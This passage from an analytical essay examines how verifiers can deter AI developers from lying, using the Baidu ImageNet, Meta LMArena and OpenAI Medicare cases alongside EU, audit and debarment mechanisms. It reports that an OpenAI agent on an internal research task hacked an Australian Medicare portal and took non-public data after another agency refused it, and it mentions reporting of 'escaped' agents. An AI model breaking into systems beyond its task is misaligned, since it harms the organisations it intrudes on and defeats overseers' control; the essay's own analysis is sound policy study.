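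A team at the Chinese search company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to get around the limit on submissions. ImageNet (2015) counted at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, although the limit for that period was about 48. More than 40 came within five days in March. Even a small advantage could matter because the leading teams were so close. BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* puts the error rates of Google and Microsoft, Baidu's nearest rivals, at 4.94 and 4.8 percent.

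The organisers noticed the breach on 14 May, five and a half months after the first of these submissions. Someone else may have told them about it, since ImageNet's 19 May announcement (2015) described the breach as "brought to our attention".

On 22 May, after consulting senior researchers, the organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with those of other teams. They also asked it to stay away from the server and the contest for 12 months. The organisers said they had "requested" this, though the press called it a disqualification. They were concerned about new entries from anyone at Baidu, in every task, because the tasks share data. The announcement mentions no appeal, and the organisers said they could not stay neutral if they helped any team review its results.

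Baidu's team apologised for a "mistake" and added a note to its paper. The company then held its own inquiry. Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist, wrote to staff that the team's leader, Ren Wu, had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. Baidu dismissed Wu, put the other four engineers under a new manager and set up a panel that engineers could consult in confidence. Wu disputed all this, telling AIwire (2015) "We didn't break any rules" and calling the allegation of cheating baseless.

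If Ng's account is right, this was a defection, because someone who knew the limit had others break it. But Ng also conceded that it was somewhat unclear how the rules applied, and that some of the engineers had heard rumours of other organisations using several accounts.

A year's exclusion is a weak threat by the standards of the auditing example. A developer loses about 3.5 from four quarters of refusal, so when the temptation to lie is 3, the threat deters lying only if the verifier catches at least 85 percent of lies. Permanent exclusion would not have been much worse for Baidu. The contest ended in 2017, so Baidu would have missed three contests instead of one.

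Wu's dismissal was probably a heavier punishment for him than missing a contest was for Baidu. The organisers couldn't have dismissed him, but by sanctioning the whole company they gave Baidu a reason to find out who was responsible. Ng complained in his letter that two or three engineers could tarnish the work of 47,000 others. A verifier that can't see inside a company can use that fear of shared blame, but doing so also punishes people who did nothing wrong. According to Ng, Wu's team had no connection with Baidu's other image-recognition research.

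### Meta's entry on LMArena

LMArena ranks chatbots by showing people two anonymous answers to the same question and asking which they prefer. In April 2025 its policy did not specifically forbid companies from entering customised versions of their models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

Meta tuned a version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, for conversation and entered it on the leaderboard, where it rose to second place. The public could download only a different version. Meta labelled its entry "Experimental" but did not make clear on the leaderboard that the score belonged to an unreleased version.

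Reporters found this out by reading Meta's fine print, which mentioned an "experimental chat version", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Two days after the model's release, LMArena said in a statement reproduced in Willison (2025) that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have been clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and updated its policy. It announced no ban or other penalty. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

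The public version of Maverick ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta's conduct was misleading, but this seems more like a dispute about disclosure than a defection, because the rule was unclear and Meta itself had published the fact that revealed what it had done.

LMArena's main remedy was to correct the record. A correction helps readers, but it can't deter lying on its own unless detection is certain. If the auditor in the example did nothing except take back the whole gain of 3 whenever it caught a lie, a liar would still keep the gain three times out of four. The developer would therefore lie, because lying would gain it 2.25 on average and honesty would gain it nothing.

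A later dispute concerned private testing. In a report reposted by the Nexa Center, researchers counted as many as 27 Meta models that LMArena had tested privately in the month before the Llama 4 release. They argued that companies could try many versions and enter the best. LMArena called this misleading and said it publishes only the score of the model a company releases publicly. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by independent sampling error, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. A fresh test of the winning version would remove this bias.

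### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the company had no clear duty to report it by a set date. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that companies could decide whether to report such incidents, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*.

The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), it failed to get non-public data from one agency and turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system. It hacked the portal and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says the data was aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and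 that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

OpenAI's own security team had found and recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare, 29 days later. It sent the email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

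OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opened with an apology at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company should have informed those affected much sooner.

 

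Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

OpenAI has faced no penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also reports that the agent broke no current law and that the prime minister called the hack minor.

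On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September. It plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and it will consider a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. The review recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026), and it sets neither a reporting rule nor a start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027.

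The break-in was misconduct by the model, and the late notice was a failure of disclosure. The late notice would have been a defection if OpenAI had knowingly broken a promise to report sooner, or had told the government that nothing had happened. The timing still looks bad, because OpenAI had known about the Medicare intrusion for more than three weeks by 5 September. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) reports that by that date OpenAI was promising a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents, after failing to report one in the spring.

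### When silence is cheaper than reporting

In the Australian case, unlike in the auditing example, the developer already knows about the breach and has to decide whether to tell anyone. Suppose the victim has a 5 percent chance of discovering a concealed breach, and discovery leads to permanent refusal, a loss of 19 for the developer. The expected loss from silence is then 0.05 × 19 = 0.95, so the developer will report the breach only if it expects to lose less than that by reporting.

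If a verifier refused permanently after every breach, a developer would lose 19 by reporting one, so it would keep quiet. The threat works better if the verifier reserves it for concealment and treats prompt reports leniently. Australia seems to be moving this way, since companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. If concealment led to only three years of refusal, the developer would lose 0.44 by staying silent, and even a fairly small penalty for reporting would discourage it from coming forward.

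Leniency can't always cover the breach itself, because otherwise a developer could order an intrusion, report it promptly and keep what it gained. Leniency should cover accidents, and the developer should have to give up any profit from them.

Victims may also prefer to keep a breach quiet. While officials were still investigating, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. Briefly delaying publication can protect a system while staff repair it, but a long delay keeps other verifiers from learning what happened.

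### Who can refuse a developer now

The European Commission has some of the strongest powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Act sets no fixed length for a restriction. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply or gives it misleading information up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

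For a developer whose profit is 20 percent of its revenue, the largest percentage fine equals 0.6 quarters of profit, but the auditing example needs a penalty of 12 when the developer has no future business to lose. Exclusion from the market would cost the developer more than the fine. If the exclusion is permanent and the EU provides a quarter of the developer's business, the threat of exclusion is worth about 1.2 at q = 0.25, and the fine adds 0.15. Together they are still well below the temptation of 3, unless customers elsewhere also stop trusting the developer.

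The Commission may also settle a case if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, by making the commitments binding and closing the matter. This is sensible when the aim is to make a model safer, but it is a weak punishment for lying, because a provider that expects a fresh start after being caught has less reason to be honest.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit can raise q, but requiring one doesn't determine who must refuse the developer after a bad result. In September 2026, leading AI companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits under a voluntary White House accord. The accord gives no one a legal power to refuse anything, so there is no set term and nothing to appeal. A company that breaks it may still lose customers who took the promise seriously.

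Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a fuller system, in which independent auditors get secure access to confidential information and check both a company's claims and its practices. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell outsiders how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
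- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

The levels matter for deterrence because the report of a low-level audit can include a lie that the company told the auditor. In the example, a one-year refusal would be enough to deter lying if an audit could catch almost every lie. Better audits would therefore let verifiers use penalties short enough that they might impose them.

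Under the proposal, an auditor could refuse to support a claim, and an audit's conclusions would lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer held. Refusal would then be the default until a new audit restored acceptance, which would avoid some of the awkwardness of punishing the company. Companies would also get a structured chance to correct factual errors, a limited form of appeal.

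A supervisory body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits of their suppliers, so that a company that fails one could lose public contracts.

### Debarment from government contracts

The US Federal Acquisition Regulation lets officials debar a supplier for fraud, false statements and some other kinds of misconduct. Agencies across the executive branch then normally give it no new contracts, although it can usually finish existing ones.

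Debarment generally lasts no more than three years. The company gets notice and 30 days to respond, and can later challenge the decision in court. An official can also suspend a company while an investigation is under way, usually for up to a year unless legal proceedings begin.

The regulation says that debarment exists to protect the government, not to punish. The official therefore asks whether the company is responsible now, which depends partly on what it has done since the misconduct. A company helps its case by reporting the problem promptly, cooperating, disciplining those responsible and improving its controls. The official can also shorten a debarment after a genuine change of ownership or management.

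By these standards, Baidu's inquiry and its dismissal of Wu would have helped it. OpenAI's new monitoring and promise of immediate notice would help too, but its 29-day wait after finding the Medicare intrusion would not. A verifier applying these standards would resemble an auditor that refuses only while it expects further lies.

A three-year limit makes debarment a weak deterrent in the auditing example, even if every customer joins in.

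| Length of refusal | Value of the threat at q = 0.25 (needs 3) | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year, as in Baidu's case | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 3 years, the usual limit for debarment | 2.18 | 0.34 |
| 5 years | 3.05 | 0.25 |
| Permanent | 4.75 | 0.16 |

If federal contracts make up only a tenth of the developer's business, a three-year debarment is a penalty of about 0.22. The penalty may be larger in practice, because other customers can look up the public list of debarred companies. But a company that expects to show quickly that it has reformed will expect a shorter debarment.

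Debarment has an advantage not shown in the table, which is that officials may be more willing to start a refusal if they can end it early. A three-year threat that officials carry out deters more than a permanent one that they fail to carry out in more than about half of cases.

### What famous cases can tell us about deterrence

The three cases give little information about q. Nobody found any of the breaches through a scheduled check of a developer's claims. The ImageNet organisers noticed irregular submissions after months, reporters read Meta's fine print, and OpenAI searched its own records. The three exposed lies could be all that developers told, or developers could have told twelve and verifiers caught one in four.

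OpenAI's review might give a better estimate of how often victims detect intrusions by its agents. The company has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and each could check whether it had noticed anything before OpenAI contacted it. The share that had noticed would be roughly the detection rate, provided the review missed few intrusions. This would not measure how often auditors detect lies.

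We can learn a little more about g from the cases. A few tenths of a percentage point could decide who led the ImageNet rankings, and Meta's tuned version finished 30 places above the public one. But nobody knows how much money those places were worth, so we can't tell whether g is three quarters' earnings or a tenth of one quarter's.

As for v, the verifiers controlled only a small part of what the companies had to lose. Baidu could do without an academic contest, and Meta could sell its products whatever LMArena thought of it. Australia had more to withhold but also more to lose by refusing, so w, in the terms of the auditing example, was large. The Straits Times describes the Australian government as keen for American AI companies to invest there, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, said that AI is "not a technology we can run away from".

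It would be a mistake to conclude from three mild responses that developers have nothing to fear.

The three cases are unlikely to be typical, since they were included because they became famous. Even if all three had been defections drawn at random, finding no permanent refusals among them would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true permanent refusal rate as high as 63 percent.

Well-known cases also leave out the threats that worked. When a threat deters a lie, there is nothing for newspapers to report, so a register of scandals cannot show how many lies the threat prevented, if any.

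Random examinations would be more informative. Suppose the auditor detects half the false reports it examines and wrongly accuses 4 percent of honest ones. If every report were honest, 4 percent of examinations would end in a finding. If 6 percent do, about 4 percent of all reports are false. A regulator could then measure deterrence by raising the examination rate for some randomly chosen developers and seeing whether their share of false reports fell.

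This would take a long time with frontier developers. Five companies filing every quarter produce 20 reports a year, and if 4 percent of reports are false, that is fewer than one false report a year on average. A regulator would learn faster by including smaller developers and more frequent claims, though smaller firms may respond differently to the same threat.
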